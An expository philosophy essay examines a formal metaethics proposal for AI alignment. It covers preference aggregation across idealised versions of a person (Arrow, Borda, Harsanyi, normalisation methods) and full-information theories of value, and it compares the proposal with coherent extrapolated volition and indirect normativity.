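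Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble with combining rankings goes deeper. We might want a rule to meet four conditions:

- It turns any combination of rankings into one complete and consistent ranking.
- If every continuation ranks one outcome above another, so does the combined ranking.
- How the combined ranking orders two outcomes depends only on how the continuations order those two.
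- No single continuation always gets its way.

If there are at least three outcomes, no rule meets all four conditions. Giving the continuations different weights doesn't help, because Arrow's theorem doesn't assume they count equally. For example, a weighted majority vote among these three Maras breaks the last condition, because Settled Mara has more than half the weight and so wins every vote.

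Philosophers have the same problem when they are unsure which moral theory is right and some of the theories only rank actions. *Normative uncertainty and social choice* (Tarsney 2019) discusses William MacAskill's suggestion of a weighted Borda count. An option gets no points for coming last in a ranking, one for coming second to last, and so on. We multiply the points from each ranking by that ranking's weight, then add up each option's points.

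Suppose we add television to Mara's options. Studious Mara ranks it between practising and scrolling, and the other two Maras rank it last. Then suppose we divide scrolling into scrolling on the sofa and scrolling in bed. All three Maras consider these equally good, so the two options share the points for their places.

| Outcomes | Points for practising | Points for scrolling | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
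| Practising, scrolling | 0.144 | 0.279 | Scrolling |
| Practising, television, scrolling | 0.567 | 0.558 | Practising |
| Practising, television, scrolling on the sofa, scrolling in bed | 0.711 | 0.770 for each kind | Scrolling |

The winner changed twice, even though no version of Mara changed her ranking of practising and scrolling. One objection Tarsney raises is that the Borda count seems to add numbers that the rankings don't contain. Here, inserting television doubles the apparent gap between Studious Mara's favourite and scrolling.

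A reader made a similar objection to Ku's prototype in 2019. Merging two outcomes that everyone agrees are the same changes the distances between people's rankings. That changes the compromise, because Ku pictures the social welfare function as finding a "center of gravity" among utility functions. She replied that she was assuming a given *ontology*, a settled list of what exists and which outcomes are distinct. This list might come from an oracle or from the AI's own model of the world.

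That makes the answer definite but no less arbitrary. A complete low-level model distinguishes outcomes down to the positions of particles. If physics allows more arrangements in which Mara scrolls than in which she practises, a rule that counts outcomes may treat that difference as relevant to her values.

### From rankings to sums

Ku concedes that her utility functions must rank lotteries as well as outcomes, which changes the method considerably. If a continuation ranks lotteries coherently, the differences between its utilities are meaningful. Adding up utilities avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem because it uses more information than the theorem allows. Splitting scrolling into two equally good kinds also no longer affects the result, as long as the utilities stay the same.

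In 1955, John Harsanyi gave the main argument for adding the continuations' utilities. Suppose each continuation's preferences follow expected utility theory, and so do the combined preferences. Suppose also that whenever every continuation is indifferent between two prospects, the combined utility function gives them equal expected utility. Harsanyi proved that the combined function must then be a weighted sum of the continuations' utilities, plus a constant.

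To see why, suppose outcome A is worth 1 to Studious Mara and 0 to Converted Mara, and outcome B is worth the reverse. A coin flip between A and B is worth 0.5 to both. If outcome C is also worth 0.5 to both, they are indifferent between C and the coin flip, so the combined function must give them equal value. It values the coin flip halfway between A and B, so it must value C there too. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture of outcomes, and only a weighted sum always meets this requirement.

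The proof supports the form of Ku's calculation if Mara's continuations obey the axioms. Some may not, since even after careful thought Mara might keep her Allais choices or the gap in her preferences between the conservatory and her mother. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Optimality, agential identity and likelihood seem to supply them, but they determine how much a continuation counts only if its utilities are already on the same scale as those of the other continuations.

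### What is one Mara's +1 worth to another?

The unit of a person's utility function is arbitrary, so halving Studious Mara's numbers would represent her preferences equally well. Practising would then be worth 0.5 more to her than scrolling, and the weighted average would fall from +0.11 to about −0.06. The average would now favour scrolling, even though none of the three Maras' preferences had changed.

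One remedy is to give every utility function the same *range*, by setting the worst option to 0 and the best to 1. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues against this with the case of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. She can save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. The absolute theory gives every forbidden act a score of 0. Under utilitarianism, the worst option is ten billion people living in agony, so saving one family changes the score very little. With equal ranges, Sophie must tell the truth, even if she is only 0.000001% confident in the absolute theory.

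The alternative favoured in the paper is to give every function the same *variance*, the average squared distance of its options from their mean. This reduces the influence of functions that sort nearly all options into two widely separated groups. Suppose two other possible Maras each rate ten ways to spend an evening. Purist Mara rates the five musical ones at 1 and the rest at 0. Easygoing Mara rates one superb evening at 1, one dreadful evening at 0, scrolling at 0.6, practising at 0.4, and the other six at 0.5. Equal variance gives Easygoing Mara's ratings about 2.2 times the weight of Purist Mara's.

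| Method | Purist Mara, practising minus scrolling | Easygoing Mara, practising minus scrolling | Weighted total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | +1 | −0.2 | 1 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.4 | Practising |
| Equal variance | +2 | −0.88 | 2 − 3 × 0.88 = −0.63 | Scrolling |

To give both Maras' ratings equal variance, we divide each Mara's ratings by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The standard deviation is 0.5 for Purist Mara and about 0.23 for Easygoing Mara, so the division increases Easygoing Mara's small preference for scrolling by a larger factor than Purist Mara's preference for practising.

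The paper tentatively favors variance, based on a *principle of equal say*, which requires that theories in which we're equally confident should have equal influence on our decisions. Armstrong worked on the same methods with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and MacAskill. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he reports that none of the methods was clearly superior in every way, but that equal range, "the dumbest" one, had surprisingly good formal properties. Adding a copy of an existing option can change the variance, but not the range between the best and worst options. According to the table in *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, equal range is the only one of five methods that passes all four of the tests on which they differ.

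The variance also depends on irrelevant information. Suppose Mara can see before each evening whether a distant star looks slightly redder or slightly bluer, and the two are equally likely. She now has four policies instead of two, because she could also practise only when it looks redder or only when it looks bluer. If practising is worth 1 and scrolling 0, the policies are worth 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The range is still 1, but the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.125. Making the variances equal then magnifies the preferences of a continuation that cares about this choice, compared with one that cares about choices unaffected by the star. Ku can reduce the problem of copies by giving each option a probability and dividing it among the copies, but that doesn't solve the problem of the star.

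A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested making the value of one dollar the same for every theory, and noted that this could give strange answers for theories in which money doesn't matter. A version of this suits Ku better than moral theories, because all Mara's continuations start from the same utility function. If they all still want to avoid migraines, we could give an hour of migraine the same disutility in each. But this assumes that the dislike of migraines stayed fixed while the love of music grew. The love of music might instead have stayed fixed while the dislike of migraines shrank, and we can't determine which happened from the utility functions.

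We may not need an exact comparison. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, develops a middle position between precise comparisons of well-being and none at all, and finds that even very weak assumptions can narrow down the options considerably. In Mara's original example, she can conclude that practising wins if she knows only that one point on Studious Mara's scale is worth more than about 0.69 of a point on the scale the other two share.

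### Compromises that no continuation accepts

The neighbour who kept switching standards would contribute both the Strict function, which always favours practising, and the Lenient function, which makes an exception for illness. Suppose the two have equal weight and, on evenings when he has a fever, Strict favours practising by as much as Lenient favours resting. Their average then ranks practising and resting equally on those evenings. Neither function ranks them equally, and he may have no standard that does.

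Averaging utilities can also lead to a choice that every continuation opposes, if their beliefs differ. Suppose one continuation of Mara loves performing, hates teaching and is 90% confident that the conservatory would make her a performer. Another loves teaching, hates performing and is 90% confident that it would make her a teacher. Each rates the career she loves at +1, the one she hates at −2, and staying at home at 0. Both want to go, since each expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = +0.7. But with equal weights, the average utility of either career is −0.5, so staying at home has the higher combined utility whatever the probabilities are.

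*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* cites the philosopher John Broome for the general result that if people disagree about probabilities, their combined preferences can't both be coherent and always respect unanimity. Ku can reasonably give up unanimity here, because the two Maras agree only because their beliefs are incompatible. Ku's complete causal model could supply the correct probabilities.

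The fever is a more serious problem. Ku defines the rational utility function as the one a person's decision algorithm would reach, but her final specification can return a function the algorithm doesn't reach in any continuation.

How much this matters depends on why we are combining the continuations. Ku calls the process a "parliamentary procedure". Members of a parliament often accept a law that none of them thinks is best, because each has a claim to some influence. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew similarly describes deciding whether to become a parent as deciding on behalf of a collective of his past, present and future selves. His future selves have a claim because they will live with the decision. But almost none of Ku's continuations will ever exist, and it's unclear why a Mara who never exists should get a fair share of influence over the real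 one.

We could instead treat the simulated continuations as evidence of where Mara's standards lead. If they lead to one answer and each continuation misses it by a little, the average should come close, as it would with several slightly inaccurate thermometers measuring the same temperature. If her standards lead to two different answers, the average doesn't accurately measure either. Ku could then report both and leave the choice between them indeterminate, but Ku's AI needs a single goal.

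### Translating values into events in the world

The simulations produce utility functions that assign numbers to expressions in a brain, and the same expression can mean different things in different continuations. Studious Mara might count lying in bed imagining a piece as practising, while Settled Mara counts only time at the keyboard. Adding their utilities for "practising" would then mix two different activities.

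Ku handles differences like this by making the utility functions *extensional*, which means restating them in terms of what their expressions refer to in the world. She introduces this step for comparisons between people, but continuations of one person seem to need it too. Mara's "my practice" and her neighbour's "that noise through the wall" can refer to the same events. Once we know that they do, we can see that she values events that he dislikes. Restating their utility functions this way makes them about the same things, but doesn't put them on the same scale.

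Ku needs the intension of each expression, not just its actual referent, to compare outcomes that haven't happened. Even if every actual creature with a heart also has kidneys, someone who cares about creatures with hearts and someone who cares about creatures with kidneys could disagree about whether to create an animal with a heart and no kidneys.

People can also want an event under one description and not under another. If Mara and her friend are the only finalists in a competition, "I win" and "my friend loses" refer to the same event, but Mara may like the thought of winning and dislike the thought of her friend losing. An extensional utility function has to give the event one number, so the translation needs a rule for combining her two attitudes. Mara might feel differently about both descriptions if she fully understood that they refer to the same event, so the obvious rule of adding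 her current attitudes may give the wrong number.

Some expressions refer to nothing. Suppose one continuation mainly wants to please her grandmother's ghost. If there are no ghosts, no outcome satisfies that desire, and it drops out of the comparison. This seems right if she wanted to please someone who could actually be pleased, but wrong if she cared all along about honouring her grandmother's memory. The result therefore depends on how well Ku's procedure identified what she meant.

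### Could a computer run it?

Ku says the computable parts of her procedure may have "super-duper exponentially exponential" complexity. Even a brain that received one yes-or-no signal per second would have 2⁸⁶⁴⁰⁰ possible input histories after a day. That number has about 26,000 digits, but an unlimited computer could go through all the histories.

A computer can finish simulating a continuation only if we set a time limit or give it some test for when the person's values have settled. The neighbour's values never settle, so a time limit might stop the simulation when he has the Strict function or when he has the Lenient one. We could average over his whole cycle, but his own standards may not support that choice either.

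The comments under *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* describe how Ku found gaps in the code. Early on, parts she had expected to define easily often needed more philosophy. Later she found mostly technical gaps, and then none until she wrote automated tests, which uncovered more bugs, most of them minor. She thought better tools for replacing complicated objects with simple stand-ins might help her test more of the procedures. Mara's three continuations are such a stand-in, since someone could use them to check the weighted average without simulating a brain.

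But a test compares a program's output with what its author expected, and the problem with gambles was a mistake in what Ku expected. She learned of it from a reader. She has described her work as a scaffold in which people could replace one component with a different theory, so a better social welfare function could replace hers. Whoever replaces it would still have to choose between equal ranges and equal variances, and for some people that choice would decide what they ought to value.

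## Why should an idealised self have authority over the actual person?

Suppose the result of Ku's procedure is that Mara ought to care about the piano more than she does. She can accept the calculation and still ask why she should defer to many possible versions of herself, nearly all of whom will never exist. Philosophers have debated a simpler form of this question for decades, because several of them defined what is good for a person, or what the person has reason to do, in terms of what an improved version of that person would want.

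### Lonnie's glass of milk

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with full information about himself and his surroundings, unlimited imagination and no lapses in instrumental rationality. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie.

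Brandt asked which of a person's desires would survive repeated exposure to vivid information, whereas Railton asks an improved version of the person for a verdict on the actual one. Railton doesn't think this verdict *makes* the liquids good for Lonnie. Facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make them good for him, and those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would give the verdict.

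Railton thinks we need such facts to explain what happens to people. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, likes clear liquids. He drinks some and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless, because Tad's wants matched his interests, perhaps by luck. If Lonnie merely *believed* that his wants matched his interests, he would feel no better. In a companion paper, *Facts and Values*, Railton says he aims to "harden up values" instead of softening facts. He also wants to keep a person's good connected to the person, because he thinks a good that could never engage them would be intolerably alienating.

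Michael Smith applied a similar idea to reasons in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his view, Mara has a reason to practise tonight if a fully rational Mara would want her to. Unlike Lonnie-Plus, who is only better informed than Lonnie and better at choosing means, Smith's fully rational person has also revised what she wants for its own sake until her desires fit together, which resembles reflective equilibrium. Smith hoped that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things for anyone in a given situation.

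### Imitation and advice

The obvious version of such a theory, that what is good for Mara is whatever a fully informed Mara would want, gets the value of information wrong. A fully informed Mara has nothing left to learn, so she wouldn't want more information. The theory therefore implies that learning more isn't good for the actual Mara, who could use it. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, named this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. A theory commits it when it explains a fact by what would be true under some condition, although bringing about the condition would change the fact.

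Railton avoids the problem by changing the question:

- On the obvious theory, X is good for Mara if Mara-Plus wants X.
- On Railton's theory, X is good for Mara if Mara-Plus would want herself to want X, or to seek it, were she in Mara's actual condition and circumstances.

Mara-Plus needs no more information herself, but she would want some if she had to be Mara.

Smith calls the corresponding views of reasons the *example model* and the *advice model*. He illustrates the difference with a squash player who has just lost humiliatingly and badly wants to hit his opponent with his racquet. A fully rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. The actual player shouldn't follow that example, because he might well lose control if he walked over. His rational self would advise him to leave.

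Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, replies that the example model can easily handle Smith's cases. He adds that tying reasons to advice gives up the link between reasons and the person's own motivation, which was the point of the theory. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, answers that this kind of advice depends so heavily on the actual person's psychology that it can't lose the link. She seems right about the squash player, since the advice to leave depends entirely on his temper.

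Ku's definition looks like the example model, because it gives Mara the utility function that her algorithm would reach, not one that an improved Mara would recommend. But copying someone's values is safer than copying their actions. Suppose Mara has forgotten a passage and the score is on her phone. A perfectly self-controlled Mara would look it up and then practise, which she values at 10. If the actual Mara copied that action, she would look it up and then scroll until midnight, which the self-controlled Mara values at 0. If she left the phone in its drawer, she would practise without the passage, which the self-controlled Mara values at 7. So if the actual Mara copies only the utilities and combines them with a realistic forecast of her own behaviour, she'll leave the phone in the drawer.

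Copying only the values also helps with a problem raised in Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011). Suppose Mara-Plus knows which lottery ticket will win. She might want Mara to want that ticket, but Mara has no evidence favouring it, so it would be irrational for Mara to want it more than the others. Shemmer concludes that a fully informed self's wishes for the actual person are limited by what it could reliably tell that person. Ku's definition specifies how much Mara should value winning and leaves her credences unchanged, so it need not imply that she should prefer a particular ticket.

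The fallacy could return where the values concern reflection itself. Studious Mara has finished examining her values and may have no wish to examine them further, whereas the actual Mara has hardly started. Ku could ask Studious Mara to rank *outcomes* in which the actual Mara either goes on thinking or stops. Studious Mara can favour the first without wanting any more reflection for herself. This would be better than borrowing Railton's question of what Studious Mara would want the actual Mara to want, which would bring back the problem of bribes, since Studious Mara might want the actual Mara to take the billionaire's money and love polka.

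### Can anyone compare the lives they might lead?

Mara-Plus is supposed to know what each of Mara's possible lives would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this requirement makes the theory unworkable. A description of a life may not convey what living it is like, so it seems that Mara-Plus must live each one. The forum post *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument and considers two ways she could do so.

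If she lived the lives one after another and remembered them all, the earlier lives would change how she experienced the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has had many kisses cannot experience another as a first kiss.

Alternatively, the adviser might forget each life before starting the next and get all the memories back at the end. She could then experience every life as Mara would. But Mara the performer may find teaching dull, and Mara the teacher may find performing vain. When the memories return, the adviser has to judge both lives from some point of view, and it's unclear which one she should use.

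Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, makes a related objection, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Eating liquorice ice cream rather than peach doesn't change your tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness means choosing whether to develop or stifle certain sensibilities. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she'd have no personality of her own from which to prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

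*Against utilitarianism* objects that Sobel's argument needs a judge who never makes mistakes. Other moral theories couldn't meet that demand either, so the argument would count against them too. The post also reports two replies from graduate theses. Stephen Campbell accepts an accurate but imprecise ranking, since we get by with rough comparisons in ordinary life. Anton Tupa thinks an adviser could assess a life without taking up its point of view. A commenter suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, we should say that the two lives can't be compared.

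These replies answer the demand for perfection well. They are less effective against Rosati's objection, because allowing rough comparisons doesn't give a character to an adviser who lacks one.

Ku's proposal doesn't need an adviser who knows every life. Each continuation of Mara contributes its own utility function and a rule combines them, so Studious Mara never has to learn what it is like to be Converted Mara. But the rule must still determine how much one Mara's love of performing counts against another's love of teaching, and that weighting isn't based on experience of either. If Rosati's adviser has too little personality to choose between lives, a weighted average provides no better basis for the choice.

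Velleman raises a different difficulty, originally for Brandt. The same facts can be presented in words, figures, pictures or sounds, and the form can affect what a person ends up wanting. Mara could learn about the conservatory from a timetable showing thirty hours of practice a week, or from a recording of one of those hours. Both are accurate, but the timetable might put her off and the recording might win her over. More facts won't settle which reaction counts, because the two forms can convey the same facts. Railton recognises a similar problem with the order in which someone learns things. He suggests that we could work out what Lonnie-Plus wants by correcting Lonnie's beliefs a few at a time, but only if the order makes no difference in the end, which he admits is a big "if".

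If Mara has a standard that covers such cases, Ku can use it. She may think, for example, that she shouldn't make big decisions from a timetable. If she has no such standard, different presentations lead to different continuations, and her rational utility function partly depends on how likely each presentation was.

### Would Mara recognise her adviser?

Another of Rosati's objections applies even if the ideal adviser can exist. Norlin illustrates it with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her fully informed self must feel empathy to understand how much this hurts them. If the woman herself has no empathy, it isn't clear why an empathetic person's wishes should move her. Similarly, if someone hates chocolate, the fact that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would like a chocolate pie gives her no reason to order one.

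This objection rests on *internalism about a person's good*, the view that something can be good in itself for you only if you're capable of caring about it. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) explains the view's appeal by asking why you should care about your own good if it needn't have anything to do with what motivates you. Supposing that you also have a general desire for your own good, whatever that may be, only raises the question of why you should have that desire. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments Rosati gives for internalism and concludes that none succeeds. If he is right, the tactless woman's indifference doesn't show that her adviser is wrong about what's good for her.

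Zhuang (2025) raises a recent version of the worry in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, unaware that there is a music festival near his flat. Zhuang asks how we could know whether an idealised David would want the actual David to go. If we can't know, Zhuang thinks the theory risks circularity, because David's good would depend on what David thinks is good. If we know because David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If we know because David *would* love music after enough experience of it, that seems to have no authority over the actual David, who may feel nothing for music.

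The first part of the argument isn't convincing, since a fact about David's preferences can exist without anyone else being able to discover it. The second doesn't threaten Ku's view, because she thinks that what people ought to value does depend on their minds. The third does apply to her view, because a continuation of David might acquire a love of music that he doesn't have now. She would answer that this new love counts in full only if his present standards support the change. They may well support it if he thinks people should give unfamiliar things a chance.

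Rosati's own alternative, *two-tier internalism*, is close to Ku's. On this view, we look at what a person would care about under improved conditions, but she must herself find those conditions authoritative, at least when she is sober and aware. If the tactless woman thinks people should understand others before judging them, empathy is an improvement by her own standard, and she can't dismiss the result as a stranger's opinion. If she has no such standard, Ku would count the new empathy as a distortion. Ku therefore avoids Rosati's objection, but may have to accept that the woman has no reason to spare her friends' feelings.

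Rosati objects that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivational system, so they can't properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that this system can include her ideals. Ku's higher-order utility function represents such ideals explicitly.

However, Rosati's conditions need the person's approval, while Ku's standards can be implicit. Some of Mara's apparent standards may be biases she has never noticed, such as giving less weight to advice from people with a rural accent. If Ku wants to claim that people already accept the standards she uses, she should count only the standards people would stand by once they noticed them.

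### If attitudes create value, why improve them?

*Subjectivists* hold that things are good for us because we have certain attitudes towards them. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that subjectivists have no principled reason to prefer improved attitudes to actual ones. We change the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with a dying battery would be as good as any other. Similarly, it makes sense to correct Lonnie's desires if they're supposed to detect what is good for him, but it's unclear why his craving for milk needs correcting if his desires are what make things good for him.

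A subjectivist could answer that actual desires give the wrong results and informed desires give better ones. Enoch thinks this isn't enough, because many theories could match our judgements and a good one needs a further rationale. A subjectivist could also point out that people try to inform themselves before they decide what they want, but Enoch thinks they do so because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that there is something to discover. He concedes that his argument has little force against a subjectivist who admits to revising our ordinary concept of value.

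In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defends subjectivism on this question, although he attacked full-information theories in 1994. He points out that a desire based on a mistake isn't for the thing as it is. If Mara wants to go to the conservatory because she imagines constant applause, she wants something the conservatory doesn't offer. We need information to find out whether she wants to go to the actual conservatory, but we don't have to assume that going there is good or bad.

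Sobel compares this to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. We'd have them clean their palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time and vary the order. We can see that these steps improve the test without knowing which flavour ought to win. The test tracks a fact about what each flavour is like to eat, not about which one is good.

One possible reply is that the taster wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, so the test only helps her find the means to an end she already had. Hubin holds a view of this kind, on which only people's actual intrinsic desires carry authority. Sobel answers that Enoch can't rely on it, because Enoch demands that Hubin, too, explain why some desires count and others don't. A bigger weakness is that Sobel's defence requires what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a perfect forecast of each option, and Sobel himself had argued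 that nobody could have one for whole lives. He acknowledges that his rationale is only as good as the forecast. It works for ice cream and fairly well for a term at the conservatory, but much less well for the choice between Rosati's sympathetic and obtuse lives. Sobel evidently didn't convince Enoch, who responded with *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked that idealisation can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. He argues that subjectivism itself requires idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. The distinction matters for Ku, who improves on what people say and do at two points. The first is when her interpreter treats Mara's tired scrolling as a lapse, which is meant to find out what Mara values now. The second is when a simulated Mara revises her values, which changes them. Enoch's objection applies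 mainly to the second, since even someone who thinks actual attitudes create value has to find out what those attitudes are.

Ku can justify the second step by pointing to Mara's standards, which are among her actual attitudes and already favour correcting some of the others. A theory that left her first-order desires uncorrected would ignore this part of what she cares about. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a narrower argument of this kind, claiming that anyone who deliberates rationally has a general interest in having the facts right. Ku doesn't have to attribute that interest, or any other, to everyone, because she uses whatever interests in correction a person has.

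Enoch could still ask Watson's question of why Mara's standards should win over her desire to scroll. He asks a similar question of Robert Noggle, whose *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* requires that a person's life be assessed by that person's own criteria. Enoch wants to know why Noggle gives priority to the desires with which people identify most strongly. Ku can reply that a standard is an answer to the question of what to value, and a desire to scroll isn't. This explains why standards settle what Mara *ought* to value, if that is what "ought" means, though it may not be what everyone means by it. Ku has suggested checking whether our concept of "ought" matches her theory, and extending the check to cases in which we ought to revise the concept. That puts her close to the revisionary subjectivists, whom Enoch largely exempts from his criticism.

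### Standards acquired by accident

Suppose a music school assigned pupils to teachers alphabetically, and Mara got a teacher who prized discipline. With a different surname, she would have had one who prized pleasure, and her standards would now be quite different. It may seem odd that what she ought to value should depend on alphabetical order.

An accidental origin usually counts against a belief by suggesting that you'd have held it whether or not it was true. If you picked your watch out of a bin, you should check it against another clock. But on Ku's view there is no independent truth for Mara's basic standards to match, so their origin can't show that they are unreliable. Enoch's watch example supports Ku here, because where you found the watch wouldn't matter if the time were whatever it showed.

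But this defends Mara's desires equally well. Her taste for scrolling is also an accident, and it can't be unreliable either. So if her standards are to overrule it, that must be because Mara accepts them as a way of correcting her desires, since their history is no better. We can test how firmly she accepts them. If learning about the alphabetical list would make her distrust her love of discipline, she has a further standard about where standards should come from, and Ku's procedure will apply it. If she'd shrug and say that everyone learns from someone, the accident hasn't undermined her acceptance.

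Ku's reply to Enoch therefore still holds for people like Mara. It is least persuasive for someone like her uncle, if he would keep his ban on doubting the movement whatever he learned, since his standards would then pass the same test only because he won't let anything count against them.

As with the practice app, the timing of the accident also matters. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes a related theory in which taking a pill that makes you approve of murder doesn't make murder right. What is right for you depends on your mind at a particular moment, so if you take the pill, you will want to do something that isn't right. This explains why Mara should refuse the pill. Her teacher may have changed her just as much, but that change was complete before the procedure started.

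### Would fully rational people agree?

Smith hoped that fully rational people would converge, all wanting the same things for anyone in Mara's situation. She'd then reach the same answer whichever teacher she'd had, and these accidents would matter much less. Fully rational people could still like different music, since Smith can treat a preference for Bach as part of a person's situation. But he thought the idea of a reason implies this sort of agreement, so if fully rational people would still disagree, there would be no such reasons. He was encouraged by past arguments about slavery, workers' rights and democracy, which had removed disagreements that once seemed as deep as today's.

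That history fits both Smith's view and Ku's, because Ku expects human standards to overlap a good deal and so would also predict that people often come to agree when they reason well. The two views differ over minds with a different history from ours. Arbital uses the example of a machine that wants only to make paperclips. It could reason without mistakes, and no moral argument would change what it does. If such a machine is possible, rationality alone doesn't guarantee convergence. To defend his view, Smith would have to show that the machine isn't fully rational.

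In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith says that his book wrongly explained what makes desires for things in themselves open to rational criticism, and that a better explanation may come from what it is to be an agent. Ku's account might accommodate this idea, because her interpreter looks for some coherence and instrumental rationality in anything it treats as having a decision algorithm. Those requirements come close to norms for all agents. But a coherent agent can want nothing but paperclips, so the requirements don't determine what anyone should value.

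If Ku is right, two people can have a moral disagreement in which neither is mistaken about what they themselves ought to value. Suppose Mara thinks people ought to care about the suffering of fish, and her neighbour denies it. They may disagree about whether fish feel pain, or one of them may have misapplied a standard they share. In either case, at least one of them is wrong. But if their standards really do support different conclusions, Mara ought to care about fish and her neighbour has no such obligation. They can still oppose each other, since she wants him to stop fishing and he wants to continue.

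This is hard to accept for those who think the neighbour contradicts her when he says "No, we needn't care". Ku can still explain why they should keep arguing. Neither knows in advance whether their standards differ, and arguing is one way to find out. But her view limits what some criticisms can mean. She has said that, in hindsight, even the most virtuous people in history had glaring moral flaws. On her theory, those flaws can count as failures if these people fell short of their own standards, but if they fell short only of ours, they may have valued exactly what they ought to have.

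Other theories that tie reasons to a person's motives have similar consequences. *Internal Reasons and the Boy* notes that many of them imply that morality isn't universal, because some adults would have no reason to do what it requires, and that many philosophers find this troubling. Railton tries to soften the result by separating what is wrong from what a person has reason to do. He uses the example of Hume's sensible knave, who cheats whenever it suits him. The knave can agree that his conduct is unjust and ask, "But what is that to me?" Railton thinks the knave is right that his conduct is unjust, and may also be right that he has no reason to be just. To say the same, Ku would need a separate account of what makes conduct unjust, which her definition of what people ought to value doesn't provide.

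## How do other ways of extrapolating a person's values compare?

Others besides Ku have proposed acting on improved versions of people's values. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wish they were. Later proposals start from other facts about a person or improve on them differently, and they sometimes lead to different conclusions from Ku's about someone like Mara.

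### Improving everyone in the same directions

Yudkowsky proposes working out what people would want if they knew more, had heard more arguments and understood themselves better. In an example from Arbital, a friend asks you to bring orange juice from the fridge, but you find only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because your friend would want it if they knew what was in the fridge. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, believing this is kind, might stop if they could see how bitter they are towards the people who wear them.

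The extra self-knowledge comes with some extra self-control, and Arbital notes that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others. That is most of what we wanted to know about Mara. If the part of her that loves the piano takes control, she'll practise when she's tired. But if she really values an easy evening, more self-control might help her ignore a nagging feeling that she should practise. Ku tries to settle this in her attribution stage, before she improves anything.

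Yudkowsky also chooses the directions of improvement for everybody, while Ku takes them from each person's standards. So Yudkowsky would expose Mara's uncle to the arguments against his movement even if nothing in the uncle's standards favoured hearing them. Many people will prefer this result to Ku's. But the uncle can ask why a version of him who has broken his most important rule should represent him, and Yudkowsky can't answer by appealing to the uncle's standards.

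The two views are closer than this suggests. A machine that looked for anything that would change people's minds might find a rotating pattern of pixels that scrambles the brain. On Arbital, Yudkowsky therefore counts only arguments that meet conditions the person would endorse for distinguishing valid arguments from mere influences. If the uncle would endorse dismissing all criticism as a trick, Yudkowsky's view has the same problem as Ku's.

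Arbital explains how "right" could refer to the result of such a process by comparing it to counting apples. You can miscount six apples, but the procedure your brain is trying to follow still has a correct result, which is six. Mara's thoughts about what to value could likewise be an imperfect attempt to follow a much longer procedure. But we know what counting is without studying how Mara counts, whereas we have to find her procedure for valuing things in the same brain that makes the mistakes. If she makes the same move in every moral argument, we have no agreed procedure for checking whether it's a mistake.

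### Letting a simulated person decide

In 2012 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a formal definition that leaves these choices to the person. We imagine an accurate simulation of someone in a quiet environment, with an extremely powerful computer and as much time as they want to write down a utility function. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever they would write. Such proposals are called *indirect normativity* because they specify how to find the right values instead of listing them. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong caricatures the general approach as putting the philosopher Nick Bostrom in a room for 500 years and hoping for a good result.

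A commenter on Ku's 2021 talk asked what advantages her design had over Christiano's, which he liked for taking fewer sides in metaethics. He wasn't convinced by Ku's stronger assumptions. Ku answered that simulating a whole person also simulates their biases, not just their moral reasoning. The simulated people might grow wiser, but they might also keep their moral blind spots, go subtly mad in their strange surroundings, or slowly turn into people who no longer share the original person's values. She accepted that clever mechanisms could reduce these problems, but called such mechanisms "epicycles trying to correct for garbage input". She also didn't want to depend on picking a person who turned out to be morally reliable.

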